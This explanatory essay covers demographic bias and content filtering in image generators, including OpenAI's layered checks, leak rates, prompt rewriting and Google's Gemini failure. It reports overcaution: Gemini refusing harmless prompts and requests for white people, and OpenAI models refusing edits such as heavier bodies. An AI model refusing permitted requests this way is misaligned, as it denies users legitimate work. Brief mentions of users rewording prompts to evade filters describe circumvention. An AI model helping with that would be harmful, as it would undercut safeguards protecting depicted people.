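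Adding context to a prompt doesn't necessarily bring the racial mix of the people pictured closer to that of the real population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with 150 prompts that each named a job, a US location or a surname, and compared 100 pictures for each prompt with census data. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people the most. Its share of Black people was also the furthest from the census when the prompt gave a surname or a location. These results measure apparent race, as classified by another AI model.

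### When the user names the trait

A user who wants an image of a woman can ask for one, and this often helps. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 stuck more closely to specific prompts and showed less of some biases. But the size of the effect depends on the model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* reports that when researchers changed the prompts to get more varied people in five jobs, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo responded strongly and DALL·E 3 barely did. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

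A model may also be less reliable at following requests that go against a stereotype. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,831 scenes and three prompts for each. For example, one scene has the prompt "a mover helping with relocation" and two versions that specify a man or a woman. The researchers made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model, and had another AI model judge what each picture showed. Qwen-Image followed requests for the stereotype 72% of the time and requests against it 48% of the time.

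The gap between how often a model followed requests for a stereotype and requests against it was widest in scenes where the model's default was strongest. In scenes where all three pictures from neutral prompts had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for it but only 54% of requests against it. The stereotype still appeared in 31% of the pictures whose prompts had asked for the opposite. When Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover, every picture they sampled showed a man. Stable Diffusion 3 had an even larger gap, 59 percentage points, in the scenes where its own default was strongest.

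These figures overstate the problem for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes that Qwen-Image tended to stereotype. They didn't test explicit requests on the leading commercial models, which may well follow such requests better. They did give GPT Image 2 the neutral prompts, and its images matched 99.6% of them but scored higher for stereotyping than those from the other three models tested. A model can therefore follow instructions very well and still have strong defaults for details the prompt doesn't specify.

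A named trait can also affect more of the picture than the user intended. OpenAI asked DALL·E 3 for an image of a concert with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Calling the guitarist Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Calling him African had no such effect on her.

Even when the requested person appears, their clothes, surroundings or actions may still be stereotyped. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) tested GPT Image 1.5, GPT Image 2 and two Gemini image models on 70 English and 70 Korean prompts. Each prompt described two people without saying which of them had some quality or caused some problem. The researchers judged for themselves whether each picture identified that person in a stereotyped way. About 26% of photographs did. The figure was ten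 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18 points higher for four-panel comics, in which the model has to invent more of the story. Korean prompts produced biased pictures more often than English ones.

Naming a trait in the prompt isn't enough to prevent stereotyped images. Some photographs used purple hair to mark a person as having a mental illness and headphones to mark a person as autistic. In one scenario, a truck driver and an optometrist each failed to help with an event. The pictures showed the driver as confused or incompetent and the optometrist as too busy. The user had specified both jobs, and the stereotype was in the reasons shown for the failure. Two older open models in the study produced almost no biased pictures, mainly because they followed the prompts too poorly to depict the situation.

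In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, for people of a stated sex, job and ethnic or national group. The prompts didn't mention looks, which users rarely think to specify. The researchers scored the faces with software trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian ones.

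The scoring software could favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so biased software alone is unlikely to explain the result. American raters also found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people for all 23 generators with enough rated images. To request an ordinary face, a user who had already named a sex, a job and an ethnicity would also have to think of writing "ordinary-looking".

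Pictures like these might even hurt people who have never used a generator. In a simulated hiring task, participants who had seen very attractive generated faces chose the same real candidates for interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen only real faces. Alvero and colleagues picked those faces for their attractiveness, so everyday output may have a smaller effect.

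### The work of correcting a picture

De Groote and Riccio's *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, from a 2026 computational-creativity conference, describes how ten artists tried to get past a model's stereotypes. Each artist chose a subject they expected a model to stereotype or censor, and described the picture they had in mind. They then had up to ten attempts to produce it with Stable Diffusion 3, thinking aloud as they worked. The website they used made each picture from scratch, so they couldn't adjust one that was nearly right.

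An artist from Singapore wanted a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono and got anime. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" solved this, but she thought the girl in the new picture looked Chinese or Vietnamese. An Italian participant who works in the games industry asked for a female AI researcher and got a glamorous white woman who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Adding "No white person", "No glasses" and "No pretty face" didn't remove any of these features.

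An Argentinian artist asked an image generator for a picture of a gay man and got a muscular, partly undressed man. He tried putting the man on a city street and then asked for him to be "fully clothed", but neither worked. He finally got a clothed man by asking for one from Japan, in the mountains in winter.

Correcting one stereotype sometimes produced another, which de Groote and Riccio call a secondary bias. When the Italian participant specified that her researcher was Japanese, the bright office became one where it was dark outside, which she read as a reference to Japanese overwork. When another artist asked for a tired café owner, the blonde versions often smiled and posed anyway, while the Gambian and Latin American ones looked serious and absorbed in their work. Before typing anything, a filmmaker from Pakistan decided not to name a religious figure because he feared the model would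 produce a caricature.

De Groote and Riccio conclude that avoiding biased pictures takes users significant extra work. Their study probably overstates how much work a typical picture takes today, since the artists chose difficult subjects and used an older model on a website without editing. But the artists also had time and were looking for stereotypes, while someone with a deadline is more likely to accept the first usable picture. A user who wants the kind of person the model already draws doesn't have to do any of this extra work.

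### Harmful pictures from harmless prompts

Users have even less control over harm they did not ask for. Hao and colleagues proposed that harm amplification occurs when an image is more harmful than its prompt by more than a set margin. Applying this definition requires scoring the harmfulness of both, and they developed three methods for doing so.

One method uses safety classifiers, programs that score text or images for sexual or violent content. Hao and colleagues ran 497,157 prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 without its safety filters, made four pictures for each, and sorted the prompts into five bands by harm score. For each band they found the score that 95% of the pictures stayed below, then smoothed these five cut-offs by fitting a straight line. A picture that scores above the cut-off for its prompt's band counts as amplification. This works even if the text and image classifiers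 use different scales, because it compares each picture only with pictures from prompts with similar harm scores. But it can't show how common amplification is, since it flags roughly the highest-scoring 5% of pictures by design.

If the two scales do match, researchers can put prompts and pictures into the same five bands and flag any picture that lands in a higher band than its prompt. Researchers without safety classifiers can use CLIP, a public model that represents text and images as vectors in the same mathematical space. They choose $K$ words that stand for the harm, such as "nude" or "porn" for sexual content, and calculate

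$$H(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(z_{h_k}, z_x)$$

where $z_x$ is the vector for the prompt or picture and $z_{h_k}$ is the vector for the $k$th harmful word. The score is higher the closer something lies to those words on average. If the picture's score exceeds the prompt's by more than the chosen margin, the model has amplified harm.

Hao and colleagues checked all three methods against human judgements of 1,125 prompts and their pictures. Comparing bands worked best overall. For sexual content, 91% of the pictures it flagged were real cases, and it found 95% of all real cases. For violence, the figures were 71% and 55%. According to the human judgements, the models sexualised women significantly more often than men, but violence did not differ significantly between the two. The prompts came from a public contest to find failures, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens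 in everyday use.

They also tried to find out which words were responsible. The prompt "person venting frustration" produced a picture spattered with blood, and "frustration" contributed most to the blood. For "black gay man", changing the race made little difference to how sexualised the picture was, but changing the sexual orientation made it much less sexualised. The word responsible, "gay", was part of what the user wanted to see. Asking for clothes may not help such a user either, as the Argentinian artist discovered.

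OpenAI reported in 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, especially pictures of women. One prompt described a woman called Sarah with her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest, as if shocked. Another described two men chasing a woman. OpenAI's remedy included a classifier that checked the finished image. If it detected sexual content, the system made the picture again, using the classifier to steer the new version away from such content.

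After these changes, the rate of unintended suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on OpenAI's test prompts. OpenAI had chosen those prompts because they were likely to cause the problem, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower. It didn't publish the earlier rate, so it's hard to say how much the changes helped. Users had no part in this fix, which relied on software that ran between the prompt and the finished picture.

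### What users do control

Users can specify any trait they think of, and they can choose among the results. Choosing only helps if the results vary. If 5% of the chief executives in a model's images are women, a user who doesn't mention gender would need to generate 59 images to have a 95% chance of getting at least one woman. Specifying the trait is much quicker when the model follows the prompt.

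Users have the most control over publication. An advertising agency that lays out 40 generated pictures for a brochure can see a pattern that no batch of four would reveal and replace some pictures before anyone else sees them, so it is reasonable to hold the agency responsible for that brochure. This control doesn't help users who are hurt by the pictures themselves, like the Venezuelan woman Ghosh and colleagues interviewed. It also doesn't help with a pattern spread across thousands of businesses that each publish a single picture.

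## Content rules and filters run by the provider

Users who can control what a generator draws can avoid stereotypes, but they can also request sexual images of strangers. Providers try to prevent this kind of misuse by writing rules about what their generators may draw and running software that enforces them. The provider is then responsible for both deciding which images are unacceptable and preventing them.

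### One request through the checks

Suppose someone using ChatGPT Images 2.5 uploads a photograph of a woman and types "dress her for the beach". According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card, the system runs several checks before it returns a finished picture.

A language model first checks the wording of a request against OpenAI's policy. It would probably refuse an openly sexual request, but "dress her for the beach" sounds ordinary. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model to inspect uploads. That model can block an image that breaks the rules on its own, such as an explicit photograph, but a portrait of a clothed woman doesn't break them.

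The system also analyses the words and the photograph together to look for malicious edits. This matters to the people depicted because harmless words and a harmless photograph can be harmful in combination. A request that would be fine with a cartoon character would be much more troubling with a colleague or a child. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes checks on requests and on uploads but doesn't list this combined analysis. Even the combined analysis can't establish consent, because the woman in the photograph may be the user herself and the picture wouldn't show that.

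If the request passes, the safety reasoning model also checks the finished image. This final check is the best protection against harmful content the user did not ask for, because the earlier checks find nothing to block in a harmless request.

OpenAI can also act against the account. The system card describes this for biological misuse, such as generating an infographic with instructions for making a toxin. Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply more broadly and warn that anyone who breaks or circumvents its rules may lose access. Determined users sometimes get around filters, and someone whose request fails can reword it and try again. Reviewing the whole account can reveal repeated attempts that a check on one request would miss.

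Other providers' safeguards may be better or worse. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ran a common set of tests on seven models, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, both image generators, and found that their safety varied sharply. The sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok show how much depends on the provider.

### How much gets through

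OpenAI tested both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts it wrote to produce pictures that break its rules. It ran the prompts through the whole system and used software to classify the results. It did the same with Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Result | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
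| Unsafe picture got through | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Unsafe picture got through, sexual prompts only | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Unsafe picture got through, wrongdoing prompts only | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

The newer models let fewer unsafe pictures through overall, but none of the differences in that rate is statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category contained, but the percentages for sexual content match one, two and four unsafe pictures from 193 prompts. With counts this small, a fall from four to one is a large percentage drop but could easily be luck. Both new models did slightly worse than the old one on wrongdoing, and that could be luck too.

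The system's checks blocked 89.1% of attempts with sexual prompts but only 11.9% with prompts in the hate category, for which Sunburst usually drew something harmless. OpenAI therefore relies on blocking far more for sexual images, which include the kind that most often harms the person depicted.

The April card gives a closer look at the separate checks. In its standard mode, Images 2.0 made 3,112 pictures from prompts intended to break the rules, and an AI grader judged that 685 of them did so. The check on finished pictures would have caught 598 of the 685, and the check on prompts would have caught 529. Together they would have caught 658, which leaves 27. If the two checks failed independently of each other, they would both have missed about

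$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was somewhat higher, which suggests that a picture that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the other. A second check still helps a lot, though less than you would expect from multiplying the error rates.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, in which it works through a request before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture rather than draw what the user asked for. If $v$ is the share of prompts that lead to a rule-breaking picture and $c$ is the share of those pictures that the checks catch, the share that gets through is

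$$v(1-c)$$

In standard mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules and the checks missed 3.9% of those, so about 0.9% of all images got through. In thinking mode, only 6.7% broke the rules, but the checks missed 12.5% of those, so about 0.8% of all images got through. A high catch rate is therefore of little use unless the provider also publishes how often its model generates images that break the rules.

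Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% in the April test and 1.64% in September's. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards in between. Whatever the reason, comparing two companies' published rates would be nearly useless unless both had run the same test. The September figures are no longer the latest, since OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November with its own system card.

### Why the rates don't apply to ordinary use

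People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Applying the test's 1.09% rate to that total would give a meaningless figure of about 44 million unsafe images a week, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to break the rules, while most people are making images such as birthday cards and product shots.

A real estimate would also need the share of ordinary requests that resemble the test prompts. Suppose, with an invented number, that it is one in 10,000. Then the weekly total would be

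$$4{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.0109 \approx 4{,}400$$

If the share were one in 1,000, the total would be ten times as high, but OpenAI's system card doesn't give the share. Real attempts may also be easier or harder to stop than the company's test prompts, and the calculation leaves out harmful images generated from innocent requests.

OpenAI once published figures from actual use. In the May 2022 update on DALL·E 2, Jang reported that less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. The number of confirmed violations is unknown because Jang didn't say how many images users had downloaded or shared. It would be at most about 450 if they had downloaded or shared all 3 million images they had made by then, and about 45 if they had downloaded or shared one in ten.

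Even a figure of 45 would include only the violations that OpenAI's system detected. The users were also a small group that the company had chosen because it trusted them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the public uses image generators today.

### Bias that passes every check

All of these checks judge one request or one picture at a time. A picture of a white male chief executive breaks no rule, so it passes, even if the next thousand pictures of chief executives also show white men. These checks can't detect representational bias, however accurate they become, because it shows up only across many pictures.

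The Images 2.5 card reports no test of demographic bias. Its hate category measures whether the system produces hateful pictures when someone tries to get them, which is a different problem from how it depicts people when asked for "a nurse". OpenAI's 2023 card for DALL·E 3 discussed that model's demographic defaults, and the company still examines some of its software by group. The model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI (2026) published in November, has a section on demographic performance.

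The card reports how well OpenAI prevents abuse but not how well it prevents bias. Cost is a poor excuse for leaving out a bias test, since academic researchers have run several. OpenAI could run a fixed set of neutral prompts before each release and publish who appears in the images. It would still have to decide how to respond to the results, for example by rewriting prompts to show more varied people, but outsiders would know what the defaults were.

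### What filters cost

The DALL·E 2 figures also show how often a filter can be wrong. If reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images, roughly 70% of the flags were false alarms or too doubtful to act on. In 2022 a person looked at the image before OpenAI closed an account. When software blocks a request automatically, the user doesn't get the picture, and usually nobody checks whether the block was a mistake.

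False alarms are hard to avoid when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example with numbers favorable to the filter, 1,000 of a million requests break the rules, and the filter blocks 99% of those and only 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 990 bad requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Loosening the filter would block fewer harmless requests but let more bad ones through, and only a more accurate filter could reduce both errors.

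Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a rate of wrongly refused requests. OpenAI does look at this for its language models. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got better both at handling unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones. Without this rate, the published figures for image generators are hard to interpret, since a company can always let fewer unsafe pictures through by refusing more of everything. Images 2.5 blocked a slightly smaller share of the test prompts than its predecessor, which is mild evidence that OpenAI didn't do this.

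Wrong refusals can also be insulting. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described two in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025), written when the company launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The model had previously refused to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make a person heavier. The refusals implied that there was something offensive about looking Asian or being heavy. They were presumably meant to protect people from mockery, but they stigmatised those same people and stopped users from getting accurate pictures of themselves.

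Some artists who work with image generators have a further complaint. They treat the model as a medium, like paint, and value its glitches and odd results. They think that product policies limiting what the model can do, and engineering that smooths out its errors, damage the medium. They would rather reduce harm by making the systems more transparent and letting more people share in governing them. This is a serious objection to filters that block all nudes or blood, but it has little force against filters that block sexual pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them, which few artists need for their work.

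### One company's rules for every user

The Decoder objected in 2022 that technology companies are bad at judging morality and taste across cultures and shouldn't have to do it. OpenAI's current tests support this objection. The 2.5 card has a category for miscellaneous content "that should be protected against", and its examples include religious satire as well as fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Religious satire is a respected tradition in some countries and a crime in others. The card doesn't say that OpenAI blocks all of it, but many users will think the company is wrong wherever it draws the line.

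A provider also has its own interests. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others (OpenAI, 2025). It is reasonable for a company to want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But a refusal isn't good evidence that the picture would have hurt anyone, because the company may only have been protecting itself.

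Users who dislike one provider's rules can try another's or run an open model, so no company has complete power over what images people can make. But malicious users have the same choice, so competition makes sensible rules as easy to escape as silly ones.

### OpenAI's turn towards fewer refusals

OpenAI now partly agrees with The Decoder's objection. TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn* reported that in May 2024 the company's rules still prohibited sexually explicit or even suggestive content, but that it was exploring whether to allow some of it in settings suitable for adults. Jang said at the time that deepfakes would still not be allowed. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of the Model Spec that allowed its models to discuss any idea unless doing so would seriously hurt someone.

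*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises how the spec sorted content into tiers. The only content prohibited outright was sexual material involving minors. A restricted tier covered content such as sensitive personal data and dangerous information. The model could produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts.

A month later, Jang applied similar thinking to images in a post. OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined.

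Jang's best argument is about the benefits lost to refusals. A harmful picture has a victim and may make the news, but nobody sees the joke or lesson that a refusal prevented. Staff who think only about the worst case will therefore tend to refuse too much. Jang reports that colleagues asked "Do we really need better meme capabilities" when people could use the same memes to hurt someone. She thinks that question is unfair because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical disaster.

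She is right that the downside of refusing is easy to overlook, but some of the harm from images is just as hard to see. A private person may never learn that a humiliating picture of them is circulating in a group chat, and if they don't complain, the provider won't hear about it either.

Allowing a picture is also a decision about content. When OpenAI ended its blanket refusal to draw swastikas, it said it would work on ways to tell educational and cultural uses from harmful ones, so its staff and software, rather than users, still have to decide what counts as educational. It chose tighter rules for people under 18, where Jang says the company "decided to play it safe". Both choices may be sensible, but a company can't make them without judging which pictures do harm and how much harm to accept. Fewer refusals give users more freedom, but they can also mean that someone at OpenAI has judged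 that freedom to be worth the risk to the people in the pictures.

This limits the objection about taste. The objection is persuasive when a picture mainly offends people who could look away, because a refusal then does replace the user's taste with the company's. But when a picture shows an identifiable person, the company is settling a conflict between that person and the user, and not intervening settles it in the user's favour.

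### The opt-out list

OpenAI's change of policy on public figures shows the difficulty. In 2023, ChatGPT removed public figures' names from prompts before sending the prompts to DALL·E 3. By 2025, Jang thought the company shouldn't decide who is important enough for special treatment, especially in news and satire. OpenAI instead created an opt-out list so that anyone its models can depict could "decide for themselves" whether to allow it.

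An opt-out list gives the depicted person a say where she had almost none before, but she has to know that the list exists and act before the picture is made. This differs from the property rule that Calabresi and Melamed described, under which the other party needs her consent first, because an opt-out assumes that she consents until she says otherwise.

An opt-out also suits famous people much better than others. A model can learn a film star's face from its training data and connect it with her name, so a provider can check prompts for the name. The model can't draw an unknown accountant by name, but it can edit an uploaded photograph of her. To honour her opt-out, the provider would have to recognise her face in other people's uploads, which would probably require keeping a record of what she looks like. Many people who want fewer pictures of themselves made would be reluctant to provide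 that record. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked what Jang thought of opt-outs for "normal" figures.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, whether or not they have opted out, so the opt-out list matters most for satire, memes and ordinary portraits. In these cases, a politician's wish not to appear may deserve less weight than a private citizen's. OpenAI treats both groups alike, which avoids ranking people by status but also lets powerful people opt out of being mocked.

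### What the 2026 Model Spec changes

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and organises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) states that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

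Applied to images, this would divide decisions reasonably. Users would choose what the chief executives in their images look like, and OpenAI could still refuse to make a sexual picture of a stranger. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what a user will get.

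The new Spec says more about what users mean. It tells models to work out a person's intentions from context, including past conversations and memories. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that would replace the person's judgement with the model's. In text, a model can often avoid this by asking a question or setting out several options. An image generator could do the same for "a CEO" by asking which sort of person the user has in mind or by offering four different ones. But few users would put up with a question about every face in a crowd, and when the system doesn't ask, it has to choose what the people look like.

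## Rewriting prompts to show more varied people

A provider can rewrite prompts to vary the gender and ethnicity of the people in its images, rather than let the training data determine them. Software looks for requests that mention a person without giving a gender or ethnicity, adds those traits, and sends the longer prompt to the image model. Someone who asks for "a firefighter" may get a picture of a South Asian woman because the software added "South Asian" and "woman" to the prompt.

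Rewriting prompts is the main way providers have taken responsibility for representational bias. It changes the pattern across many pictures, which filters can't do because they check one picture at a time. But the provider has to decide which prompts to change and what mix of people to aim for, and both decisions have proved difficult.

### How "a portrait of a veterinarian" reaches the model

In 2023, OpenAI used the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" to illustrate how rewriting worked with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. GPT-4, the chat's language model, received the user's prompt along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider. It expanded the request into several detailed scenes, and OpenAI tuned the instructions so that GPT-4 would also describe more varied people. As hypothetical examples, one scene might show an elderly Korean man examining a parrot and another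 a young Black woman holding a puppy. DALL·E 3 then drew each scene as if the user had asked for it.

GPT-4 was supposed to add these traits only when the prompt did not specify them, so a request for "a white veterinarian" should have kept its meaning.

Whether rewriting leads to more varied pictures also depends on how well the image model follows the new prompt. Suppose the software catches a share $r$ of the prompts that leave gender open and asks for a woman in a share $q$ of those. The model draws a woman with probability $f$ when the prompt asks for one, and always draws a man when it asks for a man. For the prompts that the software misses, the model's default share of women is $d$. The overall share of women is then

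$$rqf + (1-r)d$$

With invented values of $r = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$, $f = 0.95$ and $d = 0.05$, about 43% of the pictures would show women. If $f$ were only 0.6, the share would fall to 27.5% with the same rewriting. This may have been a real problem for DALL·E 3. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found that the model barely responded to prompt changes meant to produce more varied people.

### How OpenAI measured its first attempts

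In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2's defaults to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It said only that the new technique worked "at the system level" on prompts that gave no race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a twelvefold rise could take the share of users who said this from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI also didn't say how many users or pictures the evaluation covered, whether the mix of people came close to the world's population, which was the stated aim, or whether the pictures still matched the prompts. A system could do well on this measure while varying people's ethnicity where that was inaccurate, as in pictures of the Founding Fathers.

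OpenAI ran a more detailed test while preparing DALL·E 3. Early users' pictures of people had mostly shown people who looked white, young and female. To remedy this, OpenAI compared tuning GPT-4's instructions with having a language model rewrite the prompt a second time before DALL·E 3 received it.

| Instructions | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
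|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of good rewriting, and they are useful only for comparison with one another. Tuning the instructions alone added 3.2 points, while a second rewriting step added at least ten. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned instructions but no second step, citing trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience. The launched version got about a fifth of the improvement that the best combination offered.

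That may have been a reasonable choice, but OpenAI didn't say how long the extra delay would have been. Users would have waited longer, while much of the benefit would have gone to the groups that the pictures left out, who had no say in the decision. The scores also measure the rewritten prompts rather than the pictures, so they can't show how much more varied the pictures would have become.

### Changed meanings and unwanted people

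OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own or go against what the user wanted. In one of its examples, an elderly gentleman read a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" to the prompt changed his ethnicity, as expected, but also transformed the blurred scenery behind him.

Another prompt was about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potato farms and contained no people. Because of the instructions to vary people, the rewritten version still put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

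The software could also miss prompts it was supposed to change, such as a request for two people who worked at "The Bank of the People" and held signs saying "we the people". Stricter instructions might have caught more of these prompts, but they might also have caused more unwanted changes, like making a man in a potato kingdom Filipino.

### What the pictures looked like by 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives fuller results, comparing the new image generator built into GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor" and "three construction workers".

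| Result | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

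The DALL·E 3 column suggests that rewriting achieved little. OpenAI ran that model through ChatGPT, so its prompts presumably went through the rewriting step, and 90% of the individuals still looked white. The share of men was 86%, although OpenAI had earlier found that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women. The results may differ because OpenAI's finding came partly from pictures that early users had chosen to make, while the 86% figure came from a fixed set of prompts.

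GPT-4o did better on every row, but the overall shares don't show how one-sided it was on particular prompts. More than half of the prompts for an individual gave the same gender in all 20 tries. If every prompt had produced women 21% of the time, only about 1% of prompts would have done so. The model must have produced almost only men for some jobs or descriptions, and much more mixed or female results for others.

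OpenAI's measure of skew, called Shannon entropy, points the same way. For $K$ groups with shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups have equal shares. A split of 79% men and 21% women gives 0.74, but OpenAI reported only 0.27 for individuals. These numbers are consistent if OpenAI calculated the score for each prompt and then averaged the results, and if many prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women.

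Progress on race was uneven too. The share of Black people in pictures of individuals rose from 0% to 19%, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. People in the darkest of the four skin-tone groups made up less than 0.5% of those drawn by each generator.

OpenAI planned to make further progress by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of the model's training. It's difficult to tell whether this worked, because neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its card for Images 2.5 updates these figures. Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5 found almost only white people in the model's images, but it used different prompts, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's images had become less diverse.

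### What went wrong with Gemini

Google's attempt to show varied people led to the best-known failure of this kind. In early February 2024 it added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini chatbot. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, reported that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got a racially diverse group, and that requests for the US Founding Fathers also produced people who weren't white. Google paused the feature on 22 February, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

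The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems it had seen in earlier image generators. He said that Google's users came from all over the world, and that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog might want to see a range of people. He didn't say whether the tuning relied on rewritten prompts, training or both.

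Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts altogether. He said that someone who asked for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have got exactly that.

Checking a prompt for words about ethnicity isn't enough, as the first fault shows. Neither "the Founding Fathers" nor "a firefighter" contains such a word, but the Founding Fathers were real people whose ethnicity is known. The software has to account for this, and also detect when a user wants to depart from history, for example to cast a play. Refusing requests for white people is a separate fault, since those prompts did specify an ethnicity.

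The Gemini episode supports Parraga and colleagues' worry about letting one company decide what counts as an unfair picture. One misjudgement by Google affected everyone who used the feature. But users could not have prevented the pictures, because they hadn't asked for variety and couldn't see what the system was doing with their prompts. Only Google could fix the problem, and in the meantime users couldn't make any pictures of people with Gemini.

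Google's pause on generating pictures of people lasted about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that the feature would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users who wrote in English. Google said it had made technical improvements, built better sets of test prompts, had testers try to make the system fail, and written clear product principles. The announcement included no test results, so outsiders had to test for themselves whether the new version was better.

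OpenAI later published a test for the same mistake. It used prompts whose subjects should all look alike in some respect, such as "The founding fathers", and counted how often the people in the pictures had the expected traits. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. Both are good scores, but these are easy cases because the expected traits don't vary. A picture of a crowd in Victorian London would be harder to grade, since some variety would be accurate but too much would be misleading.

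### Four ways to draw a nurse in Japan

Most prompts have no historically correct answer, so the provider has to choose a target. "A nurse in Japan" gives very different pictures depending on which one it picks:

| Target | Who would appear | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Whoever appears in pictures with similar captions, perhaps from stock photography and television dramas | The mix depends on what people happened to post and what the developer filtered out |
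| Japan's nurses | Mostly Japanese women | Male and foreign nurses seldom appear |
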